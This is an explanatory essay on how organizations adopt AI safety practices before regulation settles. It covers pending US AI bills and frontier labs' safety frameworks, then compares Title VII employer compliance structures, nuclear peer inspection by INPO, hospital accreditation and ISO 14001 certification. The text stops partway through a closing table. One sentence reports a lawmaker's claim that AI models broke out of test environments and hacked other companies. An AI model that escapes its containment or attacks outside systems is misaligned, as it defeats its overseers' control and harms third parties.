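# How organizations set AI safety practices while anticipating regulation that does not yet exist

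## What it means to comply with a rule that does not exist yet

Anticipatory compliance means adopting controls in expectation of a rule, before the rule exists, applies or has a settled meaning. A control is anything that limits a risk or shows outsiders that someone is watching it, such as a test before a product's release, a locked server room, a safety officer or a written policy. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence. American employers rebuilt their hiring procedures around a civil rights law before the courts had settled its meaning, and chemical companies cut pollution partly to prevent new laws.

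AI is a difficult current case because models change within months and a law can take years. The companies with the most at stake are the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models and include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each has published a safety framework, a policy on how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. As the British business magazine Raconteur has observed, firms trying to use AI responsibly cannot know for certain that they will comply with the rules lawmakers eventually enact. How much they can know depends a good deal on what stage a rule has reached.

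### From talk to a vague duty

Britain has so far only discussed a law on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that common international principles should come before a national AI bill, and the government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree by November 2027 on human oversight of AI, openness and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation, and beneficial uses. A company that sells in Britain can prepare for those themes, but it cannot know which models a British law would cover, who would enforce it, or when.

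In the United States, companies can design their practices around the text of a pending bill, though its sponsors can rewrite it and most bills in Congress never become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would place duties on developers according to their size, including model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). There are also stages between talk and a bill. On 19 November, three House members released only an outline of a rival, the SAFE AI Act, described in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release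 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft was out about two weeks later, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

A law's requirements and start date can both change after it is adopted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On signing, Hochul complained that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed a rewrite that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The European Union postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems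 from August 2026 to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported.

Companies can also be unsure how to comply with laws that already apply. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the Act requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Either a two-hour video or a term of classes could fit that wording. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on regulatory learning under the Act, attributes the uncertainty to the difficulty of turning abstract duties into testable practices. It cites surveys in which the uncertainty made firms hesitate to invest and left them unevenly prepared. It also argues that lawmakers cannot remove all of this uncertainty in advance, and should not want to, because firms and regulators need some room to work out what a duty means in practice. Ronan Davy, a lawyer at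 Anthropic, took a similar view at a 2025 Dublin conference that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organized and reported on. Davy expected ambiguity until case law, regulators' tactics and industry standards had developed, and told companies to expect the compliance program they build for day one to keep changing.

### Why act early

The most obvious motive is that designing a control in costs less than adding it later. On the same Dublin panel, Niamh Donnelly, co-founder of the Irish robotics company Akara, said that its hospital-disinfecting robot uses an infrared camera instead of an ordinary one to protect people's privacy. During design, this only requires choosing a different part, but switching cameras once the robots are working in hospitals would require a recall. Emma Redmond, a lawyer at OpenAI, added that companies used to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law,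 are better placed to meet the AI Act, which suggests that early work for one law can help companies comply with the next.

Some companies hope to influence the rule itself. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, July 2026) summarizes a bill that would have large developers incorporate widely accepted industry approaches and best practices into their frameworks. If Congress passed that language, the leading companies' current practices could become part of every large developer's legal duty, and a company whose practices were already widely accepted would have little to change. Lawmakers can also take up suggestions directly from public debate. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and called for legislation requiring all AI companies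 to have them.

Forestalling has the opposite aim. A company acts voluntarily so that lawmakers see less need for a law. The same published policy can serve as preparation for a rule and as an argument against it, and its text will rarely show which purpose its drafters intended. The argument does not always persuade lawmakers. When Representative Sara Jacobs released the SAFE AI outline, she cited self-regulation as a reason to legislate, saying that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies.

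Organizations have a reason to adopt safety practices even if no AI statute ever arrives, because an injured customer can sue under ordinary law. Dorna Moini, who runs a legal software company and so has an interest in the matter, made this argument to corporate lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *In-House Counsel Must Rethink AI Playbook Before Regulators Do* (2026). Moini advised them to follow the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because doing so leaves evidence of diligence. Colorado's AI law, as it stood in March 2026, went further by presuming that an organization that complied with a recognized framework had used reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise. But Moini warned that if nobody enforces the framework, it becomes proof that the organization knew of the risks and did nothing.

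Customers can impose a rule before any legislature does. Moini urged companies to ask their AI suppliers about rates of false output, the origin of training data and changes in behavior after updates, and a supplier that wants the contract has to be able to answer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical research, found that practitioners within companies often cite existing and expected regulation to get funding for work they already believe in. In those cases the expected law is more a justification for the work than its cause, which makes it hard to say what a company did because of a coming rule.

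### What companies adopt when there is no statute to follow

Organizations mostly adopt soft law, meaning codes, commitments and standards that carry no legal penalty of their own. Examples include the NIST framework and pledges that chief executives sign at summits. Soft law can gain legal force when a statute refers to it, as a Colorado statute did.

A company that wants outside confirmation of its practices can seek certification or accreditation. Certification is an outside body's statement that an organization meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization. Accreditation is a recognized body's approval of an organization or program, such as a hospital, after an inspection. In the ISO system, accreditation refers more narrowly to the approval of certifiers.

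Convergence is the process by which different organizations come to adopt similar practices. Organizations may converge in their documents or in their conduct, and similarity in one is poor evidence of similarity in the other. For example, ten companies can publish nearly the same incident policy but handle incidents in ten different ways. Symbolic compliance, or theater, means having policies, offices or documents that signal compliance but don't change decisions or risks. It can happen without bad faith, as when a safety office has sincere staff but no say over what the company releases.

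### A timing decision, as an illustration

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a control now or wait for the rule. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Building now costs C. The rule arrives with probability p. If it does, the company's guess about its content fits with probability m; otherwise the company must pay A to adapt what it built. On average, then, building now costs

C + p(1 − m)A.

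A company that waits pays nothing unless the rule arrives, and then pays R, the cost of refitting late. Waiting therefore costs pR.

Let C = 1, R = 3, A = 1.5 and m = 0.6. If the rule is likely, with p = 0.8, building now costs 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.48, and waiting costs 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Building wins easily. At p = 0.4 the figures are 1.24 and 1.2, and waiting wins by a hair. Setting the two costs equal gives the tipping point. Building now is the cheaper course whenever

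p > C / (R − (1 − m)A),

provided that R is larger than (1 − m)A. With these numbers the tipping point is 1/2.4, or about 0.42. It moves as follows when one number changes and the others stay put.

| Change | Building now wins if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| The guess is sure to fit (m = 1) | 0.33 |
| The guess is sure to miss (m = 0) | 0.67 |
| The control costs half as much (C = 0.5) | 0.21 |
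| Late refitting is cheaper (R = 2) | 0.71 |

Halving the price of the control helps more here than perfect foresight would. That is convenient for companies, because AI law is hard to predict. Even p is hard to estimate. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The chance of a good fit, m, is no easier to judge. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with a uniform national standard. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws and put AI firms under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal proposals, none of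 which would override stronger state laws. The three also differed in what they required. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before a model's release, the SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside the companies, and the revised FRONTIER Act had no binding federal safety standards. A company that had built its practices in July for a single national system of audits would have had to lower its estimate of m within five months.

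A company can start on safety frameworks and incident reporting without knowing which bill will win, because the July FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI outline both call for them. Moini similarly advises companies to sort AI systems by the risk categories that state laws share, build on NIST, and draft an impact assessment template, which takes about a week. Her prediction that a federal standard will almost certainly refer to NIST and leave companies that follow it mostly compliant seems less reliable, because aligning with NIST does not prepare a company for government evaluators on its premises. Still, the calculation above and her advice both imply that companies will favor controls that are cheap and fit many possible rules, and documents often meet both criteria.

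Waiting may also grow more attractive. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI will take over much compliance work and lower its cost, so lawmakers could pass rules that take effect only once AI can do most of that work. A company that believes this should expect both R and A to fall. If both fall by a third, the tipping point rises to about 0.63 rather than 0.71.

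The formula also treats p as outside companies' control, although they try to change it. Suppose that building now, at p = 0.4, reassured lawmakers enough to cut the chance of a law to 0.2. Building would then cost 1.12 against 1.2 for waiting, making it the cheaper option. But a rival that built nothing would benefit from the same reduced chance of a law and face an expected cost of only 0.6, so each company is tempted to leave the work of forestalling a law to others. A company can instead influence m by getting its own practice written into the rule, which makes its guess about the rule correct.

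This calculation leaves out the customers a control wins, the staff it helps to keep, and the protection it gives in court. The largest omission is the accidents that a working control prevents, many of which would hurt people outside the company. Once these benefits are counted, building a control early can be worthwhile even if no rule ever comes. A company that ignores them would rate a policy nobody follows as highly as a test that stops a dangerous release, provided the two cost the same and fit the same rules. Companies that reason this way could end up with similar documents and unchanged risks, or the documents could lead to real changes. Which of these happens cannot be predicted from the calculation. The question for each case, from American employers in the 1960s to frontier AI companies now, is whether organizations that prepared for an unsettled rule became alike, in documents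 or in conduct, and whether anything changed beyond the paperwork.

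## US employers and civil rights law after 1964

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it illegal for American employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but Congress did not clearly define discrimination. An employer that recruited through its workers' friends and relatives could not tell from the statute whether it had to stop, or what it should do instead. The sociologist Lauren Edelman started from this gap in a 1992 article, according to *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the organization research podcast Talking About Organizations. Edelman argued that employers had to work out for themselves what discrimination meant and decide how to measure their compliance.

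Companies with federal contracts received more specific instructions than other employers. President Kennedy ordered them in 1961 to take affirmative action against discrimination, and big military contractors responded by creating the first staff positions for it. In 1971 the federal office that supervised contractors told them to write affirmative action plans, in which a company reviews its workforce each year, sets goals for the fair representation of women and minorities, and gives a timetable for reaching them. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, surveyed 708 private workplaces and found that 20 percent of those that had never held a federal contract had also written a plan, in some cases perhaps because they hoped to bid for a contract. They also found that 7 percent of the contractors never had a plan, although the order required one.

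### How the structures spread

Personnel managers did much to fill the gap by setting up equal-opportunity offices, writing antidiscrimination policies and creating grievance procedures, which let employees contest a manager's decision without going to court. Grievance procedures are the clearest case of anticipation, because no law directly required them. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman 1990) tracked their spread to nonunion employees in 52 organizations. How quickly an organization adopted them depended on its size, its closeness to the public sphere and whether it had a distinct personnel department. Edelman argued that the civil rights laws had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and that large, publicly visible organizations with personnel specialists were the most vulnerable to the resulting pressure.

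Dobbin and Sutton traced the histories of 279 organizations and found that new federal law on equal opportunity, workplace safety and employee benefits led employers to create departments to manage compliance. Over time, middle managers stopped connecting these departments with the law and defended them as good business. This makes motives hard to reconstruct, because a manager in the 1990s could sincerely describe an office as sound management even if a predecessor had created it out of fear of lawsuits.

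By 2002, 76 percent of the workplaces that Kalev and colleagues studied had at least one of seven common diversity programs. Employers' written policies and offices had become more alike, but their conduct could lag far behind. Kalev and colleagues give the example of university departments that began to advertise jobs openly while their heads kept asking friends for names. Sociologists call this gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling.

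### How employers' practice entered the law

Edelman's larger claim was that the meaning of civil rights law came partly from the companies subject to it, because their responses to the law became part of the law. She called this legal endogeneity, since something endogenous arises inside the system it affects.

The process begins when a statute is vague and professionals offer nervous employers a remedy. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how employment lawyers reassured clients that compliance structures could protect them from liability. As more employers took this advice, the structures came to seem a normal part of a responsible company. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999) describes the grievance procedure as a "rational myth", meaning a story about the appropriate solution, which in this case was modeled on the public legal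 system.

Companies then began handling complaints internally. A worker who believed that a supervisor was passing over black employees could go to a personnel officer, who might treat the matter as a personality conflict or poor communication. If the worker went straight to a lawyer instead, the lawyer might say that skipping the internal procedure had weakened the case and advise against suing.

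When a dispute did reach court, the employer's lawyers presented the procedure as evidence of fair treatment. Most federal judges had held leadership positions in organizations and represented large ones, so they were familiar with such structures. Once judges began to accept the structures, employers had more reason to adopt them and lawyers had more reason to recommend them. In 1998, the Supreme Court's decisions in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* made antiharassment policies and grievance procedures relevant to hostile work environment cases, although the civil rights statutes had not explicitly required either. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later applied the theory to privacy law, and AI work shows signs of the same pattern.

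A judge may give an employer credit for a procedure that does not work. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee alleged that her supervisor had harassed her. Company policy required her to report harassment to that same supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. She testified that she and several coworkers had been too afraid to use the procedure. The court acknowledged both flaws but ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do". In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court held it against a dismissed employee that he had not filed a grievance, although the personnel director had told him that filing one would be useless.

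### Judicial deference in 1,024 opinions

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) measured how common such reasoning was in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They took every fiftieth case from a legal database, and trained law students recorded how the judge had handled 45 kinds of structure, from antiharassment policies to layoff plans. They defined deference as treating a structure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether the structure was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not. Judges who made even a minimal check did not count as deferring, so the figures are a lower bound.

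District court judges, who hear cases first, deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. Edelman and colleagues found no deference in appeals court opinions before 1980, but the rate rose to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. They found deference most likely when plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on something a judge cannot observe, such as an employer's intent.

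Krieger and colleagues found that plaintiffs won at least something in 43 percent of the same opinions. With other factors held equal, each structure to which a judge deferred cut the plaintiff's odds of winning anything by about two thirds, which would lower a 50 percent chance to about 25 percent. A structure that the judge had examined and found adequate would have lowered the same chance to about 23 percent. An unexamined structure therefore helped the employer nearly as much as one found adequate, and judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

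A judge may decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards, and Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that written opinions cannot show which came first. But the association held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favor plaintiffs. It also held in 450 opinions on employers' requests to win without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences against the employee. These results make it less likely that judges were deliberately using the policy as a pretext. They do less to rule out the possibility that plaintiffs with poor cases failed to challenge the policy and would have lost anyway. Krieger and colleagues reply that their argument does not depend on the direction of cause, because employers who see such rulings will conclude either way that an ineffective policy can protect them.

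### Which programs changed the managerial workforce

The charge that these structures were theater depends on what they did at work, which court opinions cannot show. Kalev and colleagues had better evidence, drawn partly from the annual reports that larger private employers must file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, on the race, sex and job category of their employees. They matched the reports for 1971 to 2002 with a telephone survey on when each workplace had adopted each of seven programs.

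White men's share of management jobs in the average workplace fell from 81 to 61 percent over the period, so almost any program would appear to have worked in a simple before-and-after comparison. Kalev and colleagues therefore compared each workplace with itself over time, adjusted for the general trend in each year, and controlled for other changes such as lawsuits, growth and the local supply of workers. The table shows how much the estimated odds that a manager belonged to each group changed while a program was in place. A dash means no statistically significant change.

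| Program | Workplaces with it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | 39% | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | 19% | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programs | 19% | +8% | – | −9% |
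| Mentoring programs | 11% | – | +24% | – |

Plans, committees and full-time staff had the broadest effects, and all three make somebody responsible for checking progress. Training and ratings, which are meant to change how individual managers think, did little or backfired. Yet about twice as many workplaces had training as had a committee, even though training can be expensive and a committee needs no new staff or consultants.

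Even the successes were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4 to 1.8 percent of managers. The federal reports also put every job above first-line supervisor into one category, so they cannot show whether anyone became an executive. And a company that starts a committee may already have decided to promote more women. Kalev and colleagues looked for signs of this in the two or three years before adoption, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that ever adopted a given program. The results barely changed, which makes this explanation less likely, but a survey of this kind cannot rule it out.

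None of the seven programs is a grievance procedure or an antiharassment policy, so these results do not directly test the structures in *Leopold* and *Grubb*. But Kalev and colleagues also counted each workplace's formal personnel practices, such as job descriptions and written guidelines for hiring, promotion and dismissal. Each additional practice was associated with a fall of about 1.5 percent in the odds for both black women and black men, and with no clear change for white women. One explanation they mention is that formal rules can inflate the educational requirements for a job. The charge of theater therefore looks fair for ordinary personnel paperwork, which may even do harm.

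Holding a federal contract did not by itself make management more diverse, but a government review of a contractor's compliance raised the odds that white women and black men would be managers by about 8 percent each. Discrimination lawsuits were followed by gains in management for white women, black women and black men.

### What the staff could do with a symbolic office

A company may create an equal-opportunity office for show and still staff it with someone who takes the job seriously. An officer hired mainly to impress a regulator still has working hours to fill, professional standards to maintain and a reason to start new programs. On this view, the people who run a symbolic structure can later make it effective.

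Kalev and colleagues report a 1999 study by Edelman and Petterson, which found that equal-opportunity departments did not make a workforce more diverse on their own. However, the departments expanded recruitment aimed at women and minorities, and that recruitment increased diversity. In Kalev and colleagues' own data, such recruitment raised the odds by 10 to 14 percent for white women, black women and black men. Full-time diversity staff had an effect beyond this, so they probably did more than expand recruitment.

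Weak diversity programs also seem to work better when someone is responsible for them. At workplaces without federal contracts, the odds fell after diversity training by about 9 percent for white women and 11 percent for black women. At federal contractors, which typically put someone in charge of compliance, the odds rose after training by about 11 percent for white women and 9 percent for black men. Mentoring likewise helped black women more at workplaces that had a plan, committee or diversity officer.

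There is less support for the idea that an office created for show becomes effective over time. Kalev and colleagues averaged each program's effect over all the years it ran, so an office that did nothing for ten years and then became effective would look mildly useful throughout. They also checked whether early programs worked better than later ones, as they should have if the first employers to adopt them were committed and the rest were copying. The early programs did not work better. An employer's reasons for creating a structure may matter less than the powers it gives the people who work in it.

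Many employers gave their equal-opportunity officers very little power. Krieger and colleagues cite research on compliance offices that had no real authority to change how their organizations treated employees. The federal rules for contractors addressed this by requiring that the officer in charge have authority, resources and access to top management. Judges who deferred to an equal-opportunity office did not check for these, so an employer could get just as much credit in court if its officer had no power.

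## Accreditation of nuclear plants and hospitals, and certification to ISO standards

Judges in discrimination cases often gave employers credit for procedures that nobody had examined. An inspector who checks whether a procedure works would solve that problem, and need not work for the government. A private body began inspecting American hospitals in 1918, and another began inspecting nuclear plants soon after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Since 1996, private auditors have certified factories and other sites to ISO 14001, the international standard for managing an organization's effects on the environment.

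### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Until then, American utilities had run nuclear plants for a combined 400 reactor-years without a major event, according to Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*. Wallace says that after the accident, companies canceled 100 planned plants and the industry got no new license for 32 years.

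The utilities founded INPO within six months of the accident to inspect their own plants. They incorporated it before President Carter's commission released its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. Claims Journal (2010) describes founding INPO as a recommendation of that commission, so the utilities probably acted on advice they expected to receive.

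A utility with a well-run plant had good reason to worry about a badly run one elsewhere. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds that plant's own insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that the Three Mile Island accident made operators realize they were in effect insuring each other. They also shared a reputation, since the public was unlikely to distinguish one company's reactors from another's. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on the industry's transformation after the accident, Joseph Rees called the result communitarian regulation, in which an industry's members hold each other to a common standard.

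INPO evaluates plants, supports training, analyzes operating problems and assists plants that need help. In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Its inspectors include experienced plant operators, who know where to look for problems. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes how INPO monitors operating data between visits and shares practices that work at one plant with the rest. Plants become more alike in how they operate as well as in their documents, because the inspectors assess how people run them.

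After an inspection, INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public does not see the grades, but the chief executives of the member utilities see one another's at a private meeting each year. An executive whose plant has scored badly must face the people who would share the cost of an accident there.

Insurance adds to the pressure. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

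### The regulator behind INPO

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, once considered inspecting the quality of plant management. In 1982 it commissioned studies from the Battelle Human Affairs Research Center that could support such inspections. According to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), no standard followed because critics demanded numerical proof that management quality correlated with safety, and the industry resisted inspections it considered intrusive. By the mid-1980s the NRC was deferring to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on management quality.

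INPO therefore helped to forestall a federal rule, whether or not its founders intended to. INPO's inspectors, unlike the NRC's, could tell a chief executive that a plant had poor managers without first proving a statistical link between poor managers and accidents.

Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's leadership a scathing letter, and the two top executives left within months. The owner changed course only after the NRC had ordered the shutdown, which INPO had no power to do.

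The NRC and INPO now depend on each other more than ever. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A former NRC official said that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO. Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections.

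That reasoning holds for the utilities that INPO inspects, but it may not hold for newcomers. Of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot program for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully before knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. The utilities had joined in 1979 before they knew what the government would demand. Aalo has no operating fleet to protect, and it has not yet seen the savings that established members attribute to INPO.

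### How much safer did plants become?

An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2009) that no American commercial nuclear plant had injured a member of the public with radiation in more than 50 years. That period includes the Three Mile Island accident, so injury counts can't be used to judge whether INPO made a difference. Serious accidents are a better measure. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island in 1979 without another serious accident. If the risk had stayed at one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, the chance of having none over that time would be about 1 in 22,000.

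A single accident gives a poor estimate of the earlier risk, though. If the true rate had been one per 2,000 reactor-years all along, there would still have been about a one-in-seven chance of the same accident-free run. The accident record also doesn't show how much of any improvement came from INPO rather than the NRC, which raised its own standards after 1979.

Emergency shutdowns are more informative because they happen more often. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive estimated that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown cost about $10 million. Utilities therefore had a commercial reason to do what their inspectors asked, and they could see the benefits without waiting for a disaster.

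### How hospital accreditation became proof for Medicare

The American College of Surgeons drew up a minimum standard for hospitals in 1917 and began inspecting them against it in 1918, nearly half a century before Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. The Joint Commission, a private body the college had founded with other medical and hospital associations, took over the work in the early 1950s. Hospitals volunteered for inspection, and no federal payment depended on it.

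When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it accepted Joint Commission accreditation as proof that a hospital met nearly all the federal conditions for payment. It also barred officials from setting health and safety requirements higher than the commission's, a limit it lifted in 1972. This resembles Edelman's legal endogeneity, in which courts gradually came to treat employers' practices as the meaning of the law, except that Congress adopted the commission's standards openly, by statute.

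A hospital can now qualify for Medicare by paying a government-approved private accreditor to inspect it, or by having a state agency survey it. About three quarters choose private accreditation, according to Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*. The Joint Commission, one of the private accreditors, inspects hospitals unannounced every 18 to 36 months. Accreditors also advise hospitals on preparing for inspection. Their inspectors focus more on whether the right structures and processes exist than on patient outcomes.

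Lam and colleagues used Medicare records of about 4.2 million admissions in 2014 to compare how patients fared at 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 hospitals that state agencies had surveyed. The figures below adjust for differences between the hospitals and, for deaths and readmissions, between their patients.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
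| Deaths within 30 days, 6 surgical procedures | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and patients rated the state-surveyed hospitals higher. Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation had no meaningful association with mortality.

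That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. A gap of 0.4 percentage points in deaths among medical patients would mean one fewer death for every 250 admissions, and the plausible range was 0.1 to 0.8 points. The gap would have been significant at the usual threshold, but Lam and colleagues used a stricter one because they tested four main outcomes. However, wealthier hospitals are probably more likely to seek accreditation, which should have made accreditation look better than it was. State-surveyed hospitals also differed greatly from accredited ones. About 93 percent had fewer than 100 beds and most were rural, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for these differences.

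The comparison also included no uninspected hospitals. All were inspected either privately or by the government, so a small difference between the two groups could mean that both kinds of inspection help about equally, or that neither helps much.

Defenders of accreditation object to the choice of outcomes. Pellegrini (2019), in a column published by the American College of Surgeons, replied that studies should measure what accreditation is meant to improve. Of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, 79 percent were favorable to accreditation or certification and 2 percent were negative. The count is weak evidence of the size or quality of the effects, and many studies measure the same processes that accreditors inspect. For example, Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), most of whom worked for the Joint Commission, found in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality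 Measures* that accredited hospitals scored marginally better on process measures, such as whether patients received recommended care.

Some evidence on patient outcomes is also favorable. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of clinical outcomes, of which 15 reported a positive effect, 5 reported no effect, and none was negative overall. Several of the positive studies compared hospitals that complied closely with an accreditor's standards with hospitals that complied poorly. Following the standards may therefore help patients even where accreditation itself does not.

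Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, found that patients admitted during a Joint Commission inspection week were less likely to die, but mortality then returned to its earlier level. The staff apparently could do better and did so while inspectors were watching. Because inspectors come for only one week every two or three years, they see the hospital at its best, while most patients come at other times.

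The choice of accreditor seems to make little difference. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by Det Norske Veritas, which visits every year. The groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure, where the Joint Commission's hospitals did better. With 24 tests at the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one such difference. Kayfes did not adjust for other differences between the hospitals, but the results give no sign that annual visits produce safer care.

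### Does an ISO 14001 certificate change what a factory does?

ISO 14001 applies to a facility's management system. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, write and carry out an action plan, assign responsibilities, and plan how to correct problems. It does not have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer laws. A facility with a poor record can join, and the standard has no penalties for members that ignore it, although they must pass a recertification audit every year. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, likewise covers how an organization manages its work.

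Critics had reason to expect such a scheme to be mostly for show. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) tested whether certified facilities obeyed the law better. The study covered 3,709 American facilities, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001, and recorded the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each one as violating clean air rules.

Facilities that choose certification may differ from those that don't, so Potoski and Prakash first estimated each facility's likelihood of certification from its size, emissions, past violations, government inspections and neighborhood. They then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, accounting for that likelihood. Certification reduced the time spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

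The raw difference was much smaller. Certified facilities were in violation 11.4 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent, a gap of about four days a year. Most of the 25 days therefore comes from the model's estimate that certified facilities would have done worse than the rest if they had not joined. This is plausible, because facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, while those that always or never complied were the least likely. Potoski and Prakash also found better compliance among certified facilities with other statistical methods. The direction of the effect looks fairly secure, but its estimated size depends heavily on the model.

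They suggest two ways in which the standard could work without penalties. A management system helps a facility that breaks rules out of ignorance, because it requires someone to find out what the rules are. Outside auditors make it harder for a facility to neglect the system on purpose. The initial cost of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility may also deter companies that want only the logo.

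Ferron Vilchez (2016) found that companies whose environmental behavior was more symbolic were more likely to adopt ISO 14001. The same paper cites work by Aravind and Christmann, who grouped certified facilities by how seriously they had implemented the standard. Certified facilities as a whole did not have better environmental results than uncertified ones. Those that had implemented the standard well did, but those that had put in little effort did not.

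These findings can be consistent because they concern different outcomes. American clean air rules mostly specify which control technology a facility must install and what it must record and report, and a facility can fall out of compliance by breaching the procedures in its permit. With a better management system, a facility would catch such lapses even if its emissions stayed the same. Potoski and Prakash acknowledged that emissions needed a separate study.

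They also warned that the certificate might not work without strong public law. Facilities that the government inspected more often were more likely to seek certification. The predicted chance of seeking it was 1.9 percent with few inspections and 2.6 percent with many. Government inspections gave companies a reason to hire private auditors, and the law gave the management system a definite target.

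### The conditions under which private inspection works

The three schemes give inspectors very different incentives.

| | Nuclear plants | Hospitals | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the inspector? | All the utilities, through INPO | Each hospital pays the accreditor it picks | Each facility pays the auditor it picks |
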